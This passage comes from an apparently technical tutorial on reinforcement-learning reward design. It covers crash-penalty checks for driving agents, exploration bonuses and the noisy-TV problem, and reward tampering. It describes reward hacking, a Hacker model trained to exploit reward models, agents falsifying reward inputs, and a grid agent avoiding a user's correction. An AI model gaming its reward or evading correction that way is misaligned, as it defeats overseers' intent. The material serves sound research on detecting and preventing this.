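km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

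The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half trip before the crash. Here the car completes 4.5 successful trips per crash, so it drives 90 km on those and 10 km on the trip that ends in a crash, or 100 km per crash.

If the car earns 1 per kilometre and loses C per crash, it breaks even at one crash every C kilometres, however long the trip is. The designer can therefore choose an acceptable crash rate first and set the penalty to match. If the reward has other terms, the calculation has to include them too.

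Only two of the published rewards passed the preference-order check, and both fail here. The intersection reward breaks even at 0.11 km per collision. The other, from a system called LeTS-Drive, has a collision penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed but breaks even at only about 1 km per collision.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often a drunk 16–17-year-old American driver crashes. They took the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group and multiplied it by 37 for the effect of alcohol. This gives very roughly one crash per 2,000 km, compared with one per 75,000 km for a sober driver of the same age. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. Even the strictest, the LeTS-Drive reward, would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often. The worked example would need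 a penalty of about 75,000 to require driving as safe as the sober teenager's.

Knox and colleagues calculated all these returns without discounting, which they consider correct for tasks that end, although nearly all of the papers discounted rewards during training. They calculate that with γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a reward loses 90 percent of its value in 22.9 seconds. At 60 km/h the car crashes ten minutes after setting off, so the penalty has practically no effect on the discounted return at departure. That return is about 0.17, all of it from the first minute or so of driving, while staying parked earns 0. Even a penalty of a million would not make staying parked the better choice. A learner with this discount factor would have a reason to brake as the crash approached, but not to stay parked. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend treating the discount factor in the task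 definition separately from the one in the learning algorithm.

Some training code also clips rewards, limiting them to a fixed range. In Knox's example, the reward is −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination. If the code clips these to between −1 and 1, the penalty for a collision is only as large as the reward for arriving, and a car that crashes on 49 percent of its trips scores higher than one that stays parked. The designer should repeat the indifference calculation with the rewards the algorithm actually receives.

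### The case against heavy penalties

Large penalties can make training harder. A car that has barely started to learn crashes often, so with a penalty of 75,000 it would get more reward by staying still. It would learn to do that and never gain the experience it needs to improve. On this view, a low penalty is a deliberate compromise that lets the car practise.

Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses defining the task with teaching it. Whether a penalty stops a car from driving depends on how well the car drives, so a weight that suits a beginner is too low for a more skilled driver. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or treating the low penalty as temporary shaping. With shaping, the true reward has the full penalty from the start, while the penalty in the training reward starts small and rises to the full value as the car improves.

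The argument for keeping the task and the training aid separate is convincing, but Knox and colleagues did not test whether the method works. They leave demonstrating learning from a reward that passes the first three checks to future work. A team that raises the penalty gradually also has to make sure training reaches the final value, because a policy trained only on the early stages has learned only under the low penalty.

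### Detours

Designers usually find loopholes by watching a trained agent misbehave. Knox and colleagues recommend estimating the return of an episode that contains the bad behaviour, changing the episode as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and estimating the return again. If the original episode has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. A designer who can guess the bad behaviour in advance can make the same comparison before training.

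For the car, an obvious behaviour to check is a detour. If the reward counts every kilometre on the odometer, a pointless 4 km loop raises the return from 20 to 24. If it counts only reductions in the distance left to drive, and the car loses reward whenever that distance grows, the loop adds nothing. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a car rewarded for speed or distance travelled can gain reward even by driving away from its destination. They recommend measuring progress along the road route, since straight-line distance ignores the shape of the roads.

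Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loophole of this kind in the driving papers. They suspect that designers had already noticed the obvious loopholes and adjusted the reward until these disappeared. Smaller loopholes, such as the bonus that kept the racing cars in the middle of the track, are harder to find by watching the cars, which still drive fairly well.

### Warning signs

The reward in the worked example has no term for reaching the destination. A taxi that always stops halfway earns 10 per trip, the same average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues, who give this example, would much rather use the second service. A bonus of 20 for arriving would raise the second taxi's average to 20 and leave the first's at 10.

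The bonus also changes the result of the indifference check. Arriving is now worth 40 instead of 20, so with a crash penalty of 100, the break-even point falls from 100 km per collision to 55. Because a term unrelated to safety can nearly halve the safety requirement in this way, the designer has to repeat the earlier checks after any such change.

Passenger comfort is another common omission. Rewarding a car only for progress does not discourage sudden acceleration, and Abouelazm and colleagues found that several of the rewards they reviewed had no term for comfort. Adding every missing outcome may be impossible. Amodei and colleagues proposed instead penalising the agent's overall impact on its environment, but Knox and colleagues warn that this penalty can have the same problems as shaping. Some outcomes are also hard to measure. Surveying passengers after every ride would disturb them,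 and their answers could be biased, so Knox and colleagues suggest that whether a passenger uses the service again might be a better measure.

Overlapping terms cause the opposite problem. Suppose the crash penalty of 100 already includes 30 for repairs to the car, and another engineer adds a separate repair penalty. The total penalty for a crash is now 130, although the designer still thinks it is 100. Deleting the repair penalty would also remove the penalty for ordinary wear, which the crash penalty does not cover. It is better to limit the crash penalty to harm to people and other property, and let the repair penalty cover the car.

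This kind of double counting is easier to spot if every term is in the same unit. Knox and colleagues propose using money, which would also remove the need to choose weights by intuition. Some conversions already exist. For example, in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure that agencies use to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death.

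Trial-and-error design means training an agent, disliking the result, adjusting the reward and training again. All eight teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had used this method. The resulting reward may suit only the algorithm and the length of training used in the trials, and in later experiments experts did overfit rewards in this way. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, and for revising the true reward if the agent's behaviour reveals that the designer had misunderstood the task.

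Writing down the full specification can expose problems by itself. Only 1 of the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely gave the reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step in full. For the other nine, they had to ask the authors for the missing details. The intersection reward shows why these details matter. It subtracts 0.01 per 0.2-second time step, so a car that waits until a 20-second limit loses 1. The same paper used a 60-second limit when the car's view was blocked, and a car that waits that long loses 3. If nothing else changes, the break-even point falls from 0.11 km per collision to about 0.05, so the longer limit more than doubles the acceptable crash rate.

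### Scoring the preference order

A designer who compares many pairs of episodes may want a number instead of a list of passes and failures. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed one called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of episodes, and the designer ranks the same set by return. If P pairs come out in the same order, Q pairs in the opposite order and there are no ties, the score is

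(P − Q)/(P + Q)

It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The set can include lotteries as well as single episodes, so the same measure can also cover the indifference check.

With a crash penalty of 100, the car's returns are 20 for arriving, 9 for a lottery with a 90 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of crashing, 0 for staying parked and −90 for a certain crash. Most people would rather leave the car parked than take a one-in-ten chance of crashing, so their ranking and the reward function's agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one. The score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Muslimani and colleagues get the same score in a driving example with slightly different returns.

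A score of 0.67 may understate the problem, because the one disagreement is over a crash on every tenth trip and the score gives each pair the same weight, however strongly people feel about it. Raising the penalty to 200 would correct that pair and give a perfect score of 1, but the car would still break even at one crash every 200 km. A perfect score is informative only if the set includes the comparisons that matter, such as a lottery at the highest crash rate people would accept.

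Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps in practice by asking 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of rewards for a small grid world, where an agent has to find food and water. Without the score, participants picked the reward that trained better policies 65 percent of the time, and about half of them did no better than chance. With the score they were right 93 percent of the time, and adding a chart of the two rankings raised this to 95 percent. The test favoured the score because the researchers produced the "expert" ranking from the same metric they used to judge the trained policies. They also did not count the time a real expert would need to rank the episodes. Still, the result without the score suggests that even experienced people find it hard to judge a reward by reading it.

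*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that used a harder task and a human expert's preferences. Eleven practitioners set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. Everyone could see the return of each recorded landing attempt and which attempts the expert preferred, but only six also saw the score. Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad in 63 percent of test runs, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but with groups this small, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

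Seeing the score reduced the work only slightly. People who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who did not. The researchers therefore trained reward models directly on people's preferences, using a smooth version of the score. Knox and colleagues recommend applying the same sanity checks to learned rewards, because there is usually no known true reward to compare them with.

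### Automated audits

Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from the eight manual checks, which they considered hard to apply. They thought driving was too complex for anyone to verify by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour. They called for automatic validation and suggested starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations. Such a program could supply episodes that a designer would not think of, but somebody would still have to decide which are worse.

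Automatic checks are more necessary when a language model writes the reward. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses the term "reward as code" for an approach in which the model writes a program that turns features of the environment into a number. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) automates the preference-order check. Its evaluator recalculates the returns of recorded episodes under the new reward and accepts the reward as order-preserving if the successes score higher than the failures. This avoids training a new agent for every draft reward.

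The test is useful and takes little effort, but the car's reward with a crash penalty of 5 would pass it, because arriving earns 20, more than either failure. Crashing earns 5 while staying parked earns 0, and the test misses this fault because it only compares successes with failures. To catch it, the designer would also have to rank the failures.

Several audits from 2025 and 2026 examine learned reward models, which are neural networks that score a language model's answers. These audits look for weaknesses in how a network scores answers, so they do not transfer directly to a formula with a handful of weights. For example, *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical tests to check whether a reward model becomes systematically less confident in the right preferences when its inputs change in realistic ways.

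*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to an automated search for loopholes. It trains one language model, the Hacker, to find answers that exploit the reward model, and a classifier, the Auditor, to detect them. A Hacker trained only to cheat on coding tasks also became 22.5 percent more sycophantic. In principle, a similar method could search for driving episodes that have a high return but that people would rank low.

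*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) uses a strong verifier to check a limited number of answers during training, and corrects the reward of any hack it finds. The choice of which answers to check matters because the training method compares each answer with others to the same prompt. If every answer to a prompt is the same hack, correcting them all leaves them with equal rewards, and the agent learns nothing from the audit.

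## Adding exploration bonuses and other internal rewards

The checks so far assume that a given episode always earns the same reward. Exploration bonuses break this assumption because they depend on what the agent has already seen. The same route through a building can earn a large bonus in the first episode and almost nothing in the thousandth. Designers use these bonuses anyway when the task reward is so rare that the agent would otherwise have nothing to learn from.

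### How the bonuses work

The simplest bonus depends on n, the number of times the agent has visited a state. With a bonus of α/n, the first visit to a state earns α, the second α/2 and the third α/3. In a large environment the agent may never see the same state twice, so designers use pseudo-counts, which estimate how often it has seen similar ones.

A prediction-error bonus rewards the agent for reaching states that a neural network predicts badly. The best-known version is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). It encodes each observation as a list of numbers, φ(s), and predicts the next encoding from the current one and the action. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the bonus as

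bonus = (c/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and c is a constant. If the network predicts (0.5, 0.3) and the encoding turns out to be (0.2, 0.7), the squared distance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The network keeps training on what the agent sees, so in a predictable environment the bonus shrinks as the agent returns to familiar places.

Random network distillation (RND) computes a bonus from two networks, without predicting what happens next. The first network has fixed random weights and turns each state into a list of numbers. The second learns to copy that output. The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs, which is large in states unlike those the second network has trained on. RND is competitive with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) and needs much less computation, according to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*.

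Episodic novelty compares a state only with others from the same episode. The bonus α/n becomes episodic if the designer resets the counts at the start of each episode. This bonus does not fade over training, so a robot that has already explored the building can still collect it by travelling the corridors again.

Some internal rewards measure things other than novelty. Empowerment rewards the agent for reaching states that give it more control over what happens next. Other methods use a language model's judgements of events, or reward the agent for relieving simulated needs. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) rewards the relief of simulated needs with a formula that limits how much reward the agent can earn in an episode.

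### Weighing the bonus against the task

Besides the mix introduced earlier, (1 − λ) × task reward + λ × bonus, designers often leave the task reward at full strength and give only the bonus a weight:

r = task reward + β × bonus

Dividing the earlier mix by 1 − λ gives this formula, with β = λ/(1 − λ), so a λ of 1/3 corresponds to a β of 0.5. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so the two forms can represent the same preferences. But raising λ in the earlier mix also shrinks the task reward, which can affect a learning algorithm that does not rescale its rewards.

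Suppose the delivery robot starts beside a television that shows random images. The robot has a prediction-error bonus, which after weighting pays 0.2 for every move spent watching and nothing elsewhere. Delivery takes 20 moves, earns 10 and ends the episode. Without discounting or an energy penalty, a 200-move episode gives these returns:

| Behaviour | Task reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
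| Drive straight to the door | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Watch until time runs out | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Watch for 180 moves, then deliver | 10 | 36 | 46 |

Watching for the whole episode yields more reward than driving straight to the door whenever the weighted bonus is above 0.05 per move. As with the checkpoint bonus, a longer episode lowers this threshold. Even below the threshold, watching until the last moment and then delivering yields more than delivering right away, unless delay reduces the reward.

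A bonus that shrinks with each visit does less harm, and how much less depends on how fast it shrinks. With α = 0.5, a robot that stays in one cell for 200 moves earns about 2.9 from a bonus of α/n, well below the reward for delivery. With α/√n, another common choice, it earns about 13.4.

### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues tested this problem in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze and showing random images on it. The network cannot predict random images, so watching them keeps producing prediction errors however long it trains. The television slowed learning drastically, but the agents sometimes still converged on the task reward. Later papers often overstate this result by describing the agents as "addicted" to the screen.

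*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* cites a 2023 project in which animated scenery in Pokémon caused a problem similar to that of a noisy screen for an agent learning to play the game. Random network distillation (RND) is less susceptible to noise, but agents trained with it start to take noticeable risks once they have collected all the easy bonuses.

More recent work suggests that a curiosity bonus can go wrong without any obvious source of noise. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) tested ICM in MultiRoom, where the agent has to cross a series of rooms to reach a goal. MultiRoom is part of MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds with rare rewards. ICM kept rewarding the agent for turning on the spot, and in larger environments the agent spent more of its training turning instead of crossing rooms.

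In the smallest environment, the ICM agent finished slightly below an agent trained on the task reward alone. Both used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm. ICM clearly helped with three or four rooms but had almost no advantage with six. An agent using the paper's alternative way of computing the bonus still solved the six-room task. The result supports the concern behind the television experiment, but it also shows that a bonus can both help and distract an agent in the same family of tasks.

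### Bonuses that fade or run out

The most direct remedy is to reduce β to zero during training, as Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping does. This guarantees that the final objective is correct, but not that the agent will learn to pursue it. The robot goes back to searching at random if the bonus fades before it has found the door, and if the bonus fades too late, little training remains to undo the habits it encouraged.

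A designer can also limit the total bonus. If the robot receives 0.5 for its first visit to each cell in an episode and the building has 18 reachable cells, the bonus can never exceed 9, so a robot that never delivers cannot earn more than one that does. With 40 reachable cells, the limit would be 20, which is more than the delivery reward. Even with a limit of 9, the robot can gain by visiting extra cells before it delivers, so the designer still needs to penalize delay. The designer also has to know how many states can give a bonus, which is easy when counting cells but hard when the bonus comes from a neural network's prediction errors.

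### Taking the bonus back

Another option is to give the bonus during the episode and deduct it later. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) does this for agents that follow instructions in BabyAI, a grid-world platform. An agent told to put a red ball next to a green key earns a bonus for completing a simpler instruction, such as "go to the red ball". One classifier detects when the agent has completed a simple instruction, and another learns which simple instructions help with the main task. Each simple instruction earns a bonus at most once per episode, so the agent can't collect more by repeating it.

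If the agent completes the main task, ELLA subtracts all the bonuses, adjusted for discounting, on the last step. A successful episode therefore has the same return as it would without bonuses. The agent keeps its bonuses in failed episodes, because deducting them would give every failure a return of zero and remove the incentive to try subtasks.

This makes the size of the bonus important. Mirchandani and colleagues want every failed episode to earn less than any episode of an optimal policy, and derive the condition

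bonus < γᴴ × r_H / K

where H is the time limit, r_H the reward for succeeding at the last moment and K the number of simple instructions. In one BabyAI task, H is 128, K is 36 and r_H is 2. If γ is 0.99, each bonus has to be below about 0.015, while a quick success earns nearly 20. Knowing more about the task relaxes the limit. If an optimal policy never needed more than 30 steps and only five simple instructions were available, the same reasoning would allow a bonus of about 2.3.

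The condition compares single episodes, so it does not cover tasks in which success depends partly on luck. Suppose one route succeeds 90 percent of the time and passes no checkpoints, while another succeeds 85 percent of the time and passes five checkpoints worth 1 each. With a task reward of 10 and no discounting, the first route averages 9. The second averages 9.25, with 8.5 from successes and 0.75 from bonuses kept after failures, even though it succeeds less often.

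Mirchandani and colleagues compared ELLA with PPO and an earlier language-based shaping method in six BabyAI environments, with three training runs per method. ELLA learned faster in most of them. It gave no advantage when the simple instructions were nearly as hard as the main task, and only a slight one when there were more than 1.5 million possible instructions. The classifier that recognises when a simple task is complete also needed 15,000 positive and negative example pairs for each type of task.

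### Making any bonus potential-based

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, deduct the bonus whether or not the episode succeeds. Their method pays the bonus F₀, F₁, and so on as usual until the last step of an N-step episode, when it replaces the bonus with

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

The discounted bonuses then add up to zero. Forbes and colleagues prove that this preserves the optimal policies if each bonus depends only on present and past actions. ICM and RND meet this condition, but empowerment generally does not, because it depends on what the agent could do later.

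The method adds almost no computation, but the final deduction can be large. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 on the first of 200 moves leads to a deduction of about 3.7 on the last. Early in training, this can cause the agent to undervalue places it reaches late in an episode, often including the goal. Forbes and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, so that the expected deduction is zero.

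The longer paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalises the idea as Generalized Reward Matching, which lets the designer choose when to deduct each bonus. Deducting it after one or ten steps avoids a large final deduction, but waiting longer gives the agent more time to benefit from the bonus before learning that it is worth nothing overall.

The researchers tested these choices in MiniGrid's DoorKey task, in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. They added an episodic bonus of α/n. Near the goal, waiting one more step in a cell visited n times pays when

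α/(n + 1) > 1 − γ

With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the agent never gains by waiting. With γ = 0.995, it gains by waiting two extra steps in a newly entered cell when α is 0.02, and three when α is 0.025. The table gives the average episode length after training, where episodes are limited to 640 steps. The potential-based versions all subtract the average bonus.

| Reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
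|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Deducted at the end | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Deducted after 10 steps | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Deducted after 1 step | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

Agents with the ordinary bonus took far longer to reach the goal in the two settings that reward waiting, but agents without a bonus failed in both. When each bonus was deducted after one or ten steps, the agent explored and still took short routes. Subtracting the average mattered most when the deduction came at the end, because without this subtraction the agent failed in both of the harder settings. Each result appears to come from a single training run with 16 copies of the environment, so differences of a step or two are not reliable.

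A guarantee about optimal policies does not ensure that training will find an optimal policy. In a simple cliff-walking task, an agent with an ordinary RND bonus never reached the goal, while an agent with the potential-based version with the average subtracted performed as well as one trained without a bonus. On a much longer cliff, the agent with the potential-based bonus earned significantly more reward than the agent without a bonus, but none of the agents learned a stable policy.

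*Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes et al., 2025), the strongest follow-up on behaviour, measured how three bonuses affected agents in MiniGrid. The bonuses raised the agents' initial rewards but also changed how they played. Generalized Reward Matching reduced reward hacking in some scenarios. The same five researchers developed this method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

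### Constraining the task return

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, take another approach called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). It looks for the policy with the highest combined return among those with the best possible task return:

maximise J_mix(π), subject to J_task(π) = max J_task

J_task is the expected task return and J_mix is the expected return including the bonus. Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as the standard. The mixed policy trains on

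(1 + μ) × task reward + bonus

where μ is at least zero and controls how much the task reward counts. When μ is 0 both parts have their original weights, and when μ is 4 the task reward counts five times as much.

Training alternates between two stages. In one, the mixed policy acts in the environment and the task-only policy learns from the resulting data. In the other, the task-only policy acts and the mixed policy learns. EIPO switches stages when the current one stops making progress. After each stage that trains the mixed policy, EIPO compares the two policies' estimated task returns. It raises μ to give the bonus less weight if the mixed policy is behind, and lowers μ if the mixed policy is ahead.

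Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with RND on 61 Atari games, with at least five training runs per game and method. They estimated how likely one method was to beat another across the games, which measures how consistently a method wins but not by how much. Ordinary RND had a 49 percent chance of beating PPO without a bonus, so on average the bonus did not help. EIPO had a 65 percent chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 62 to 67 percent. It also had a 59 percent chance of beating a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule.

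The advantage did not come at the expense of games that need exploration. In the games where RND beat PPO, EIPO's average PPO-normalised score was 436, compared with 427 for the best version of RND, although both estimates were very uncertain. In most games μ rose during training, as it would if the bonus were faded out on a schedule. In Carnival it fell near the end, and the score jumped at the same time. Chen and colleagues also tried several bonus weights for RND on a smaller set of games and found none that worked consistently.

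EIPO's guarantee holds only if the optimisation is exact. In practice, each policy learns partly from the other's data, which works only while the two behave similarly, and the constraint uses the best task-only policy found so far as its benchmark. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* criticises EIPO for lacking a general guarantee and for needing extra networks and settings. The constraint also permits delay when the task return doesn't depend on time taken. The robot that watches television for 180 moves and then delivers has the same undiscounted task return as one that drives straight to the door, but it collects more exploration bonus, so even exact optimisation would select it.

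EIPO's gains were less consistent with ICM than with RND. Chen and colleagues suggested this might be because RND is a better bonus. However, when *ARM-FM* (2025) compared bonuses on DoorKey tasks, ICM consistently beat RND and a third method based on disagreement between predictions. The best bonus seems to depend on the environment, so it makes sense to test more than one.

### Learning the bonus

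Instead of choosing a formula, the designer can train the bonus to improve the task return. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, use one set of parameters, θ, for the policy and another, η, for the bonus. Each round, the algorithm first changes θ to increase the combined return, giving a new policy θ′. It then calculates how a different bonus would have changed that update, and how the change would have affected the task return:

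∇_η J_task = ∇_θ′ J_task × ∇_η θ′

The algorithm moves η in the direction of this gradient. This increases the bonus for an action if a larger bonus would have led to a policy with a higher task return. The algorithm trains the policy on both rewards but uses only the task reward to update η.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games and several simulated movement tasks, and it improved performance on most of them. They searched 24 combinations of settings for each game and plotted the best results, which favours the method. They also chose games in which the baseline agent already performed well.

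A learned bonus offers no general guarantee against a poor policy, and it needs some task reward to learn from. If no episode reaches the door, the estimated gradient is zero and the bonus cannot improve. A learned bonus may therefore speed up learning on a task the agent can already do in part, but it cannot replace a novelty bonus when success is extremely rare. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) proposes a related method that trains the bonus to change the policy in a similar way to the task reward.

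### Choosing a method

Designers should first train on the task reward alone. If the agent reaches the goal regularly, an exploration bonus is probably unnecessary and may make the final policy worse, as it did in the smallest MultiRoom environment. If the agent rarely succeeds, the designer should prefer a bonus with a known limit, keep that limit below the task reward, and ensure that delay lowers the agent's return. When no such limit is available, a potential-based bonus with a short delay before each deduction is a good default for episodes that end. The other methods suit narrower cases.

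Designers should also test every combination of internal rewards they intend to use, because rewards that work well alone can fail together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) tests sums of two or three bonuses. In *Wireheading and Misalignment by Composition on NetHack*, D'Oro describes agents trained on two rewards. Each reward alone produced the intended behaviour, but the combination produced misaligned behaviour, though only with some wordings of the prompt given to the language model that supplied one of the rewards.

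| Method | When to choose it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fading bonus | The agent needs help only early in training | Task return falls, or stays near zero, as the bonus disappears |
| Limited bonus | The designer can calculate the most an episode can earn | Episodes get longer without more successes |
| ELLA | The task has recognisable subtasks | Failed episodes complete more subtasks while the success rate stays flat |
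| Potential-based bonus | Episodes end and the bonus does not depend on future actions | The agent avoids states late in the episode, or learns no faster than without a bonus |
| EIPO | The right weight is unknown and a second policy is affordable | The mixed policy's task return stays below the task-only policy's while μ keeps rising |
| Learned bonus | The agent already earns some task reward | The bonus hardly changes, or task return is no better than with the task reward alone |

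## Testing whether the agent can change what the reward reads

Many internal rewards depend on records that the agent's own program keeps, such as the delivery robot's table of visited cells. If an action can alter those records, the agent can earn the reward without doing what the designer wanted to encourage. Engineers who check a reward function on paper can easily miss this, because they assume the function reads accurate data. They also have to find out which data the agent can alter, and what happens in training when it can.

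### The function and its input

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the program that turns information into reward, or the feedback that trains that program. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program unchanged but falsifies the information the program receives. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stop driving.

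They illustrate both kinds with a small grid world in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function at first rewards rocks by mistake. It changes to rewarding diamonds if the agent walks past a user. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and 1. To get the most reward, it sets both values to 1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. Walking around the user to avoid the correction would also count as tampering, because the designer was relying on that correction.

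In a second version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in its view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most by filling the view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

Some changes to the input are legitimate, such as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes the relationship between the world and the observation outside the range the designer intended. They also point out that sharing a camera with the reward function gives the agent some reason to keep the picture accurate, because it needs the picture to navigate. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can block that camera without affecting its own view.

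### Making an inventory

The designer can apply this distinction by listing every variable, file, sensor and counter that the reward reads, and asking which of them an action can alter. The delivery robot's list might begin like this:

| What the reward reads | Terms that use it | Action that could alter it | Kind of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of visited cells | Novelty | Bumping the dock, which restarts the robot | Input |
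| Position estimate | Delivery, checkpoint, novelty | Pushing a movable location beacon | Input |
| Address on the parcel | Delivery | Rubbing the label against a wall until the scanner misreads it | Input |
| File of weights | All | None, because every action is a move | Function |

The designer can check such a list with a method from Everitt and colleagues, which represents the system as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that variable, to a reward. No such chain passes through the robot's file of weights, so the designer can cross the file off the list. If someone gave the robot a command for installing its own updates, there would be such a chain, and the file would have to go back on. The designer can use the diagram to rule out tampering, but not to show that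 tampering would increase the reward, because a chain of arrows means only that an influence is possible.

The diagram can leave out anything the designer doesn't know about the system, so it is worth testing as well. An engineer can save the value of each item on the list, run every action from many different states, and check which values changed. The test should include restarts, crashes and time limits, which often reset counters. Any item that changes without a matching change in the building needs an explanation.

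### A capped reward with a reset button

The inventory may turn up a counter that the agent can reset but has little to gain from resetting, because the reward that reads it is always small. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests whether such a counter is safe to leave alone. It deliberately adds a tampering action and compares training with and without it. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its experiments use two small grid worlds from MiniGrid.

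One is DoorKey, in which the agent must unlock a door to reach a goal, again within 640 steps. In the other, KeyCorridor, the agent has 270 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. An agent that succeeds on step t of an episode limited to T steps earns 1 − 0.9t/T, so a quick solution earns nearly 1.

The internal reward imitates the relief of hunger. The agent has three needs, to explore, to grasp and to open, and each starts an episode at 0.5. Every step adds a small amount g to each need, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door lowers the matching need by 1, though never below zero. The drive D is the sum of the three squared needs, and the reward is the amount by which it falls:

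reward = D before the step − D after the step

At the start, D is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Ignoring growth, a new view then earns 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, and picking up the key earns 0.25. The tampering action sets all three needs to zero, so taking it on the first step earns about 0.75. This is input tampering, as defined above, because the action changes the needs that the reward function reads but does not change the function itself.

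No episode can earn more than 0.75 from this reward, with or without the reset. Without discounting, the rewards over T steps add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

D is a sum of squares, so D_T cannot be negative and the total cannot exceed D₀, which is 0.75. With a discount factor γ, the total becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_{T−1}) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

The two amounts subtracted from D₀ are again never negative, so the same limit holds. A reset only sets D to zero, a value it could have anyway, so resets do not affect the proof.

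An episode that fails therefore earns at most 0.75. To check that success earns more, Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts per task and calculated its discounted return. In DoorKey with g = 1/160, the lowest return was 1.419. When the agent could also press the reset once or twice along the way, the lowest return among the layouts' best solutions was 1.481. The corresponding figures for KeyCorridor were 1.540 and 1.558. The best policy would thus tamper briefly and still solve the task.

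At the fastest growth rate, 1/20, the needs rose so quickly that the shortest DoorKey solution did no better than the limit on 35 of the 200 layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up again once on the way raised the result above the limit on every layout. Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments. They assume an agent that sees the whole layout, but the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 area.

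### What the trained agents did

Metoyer trained each agent with PPO for 2 million steps. A seed (a training run with its own random numbers) counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes over the last tenth of training. Some runs used advantage normalisation, a common PPO setting that rescales the advantages in each small batch of data to a standard size. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent expected.

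| Task and growth rate | Advantage normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 seeds with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. The internal reward helped as long as the agent could not tamper with it. With normalisation on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 seeds. Adding the internal reward at a growth rate of 1/160 raised this to 20, and also adding the reset lowered it to 1.

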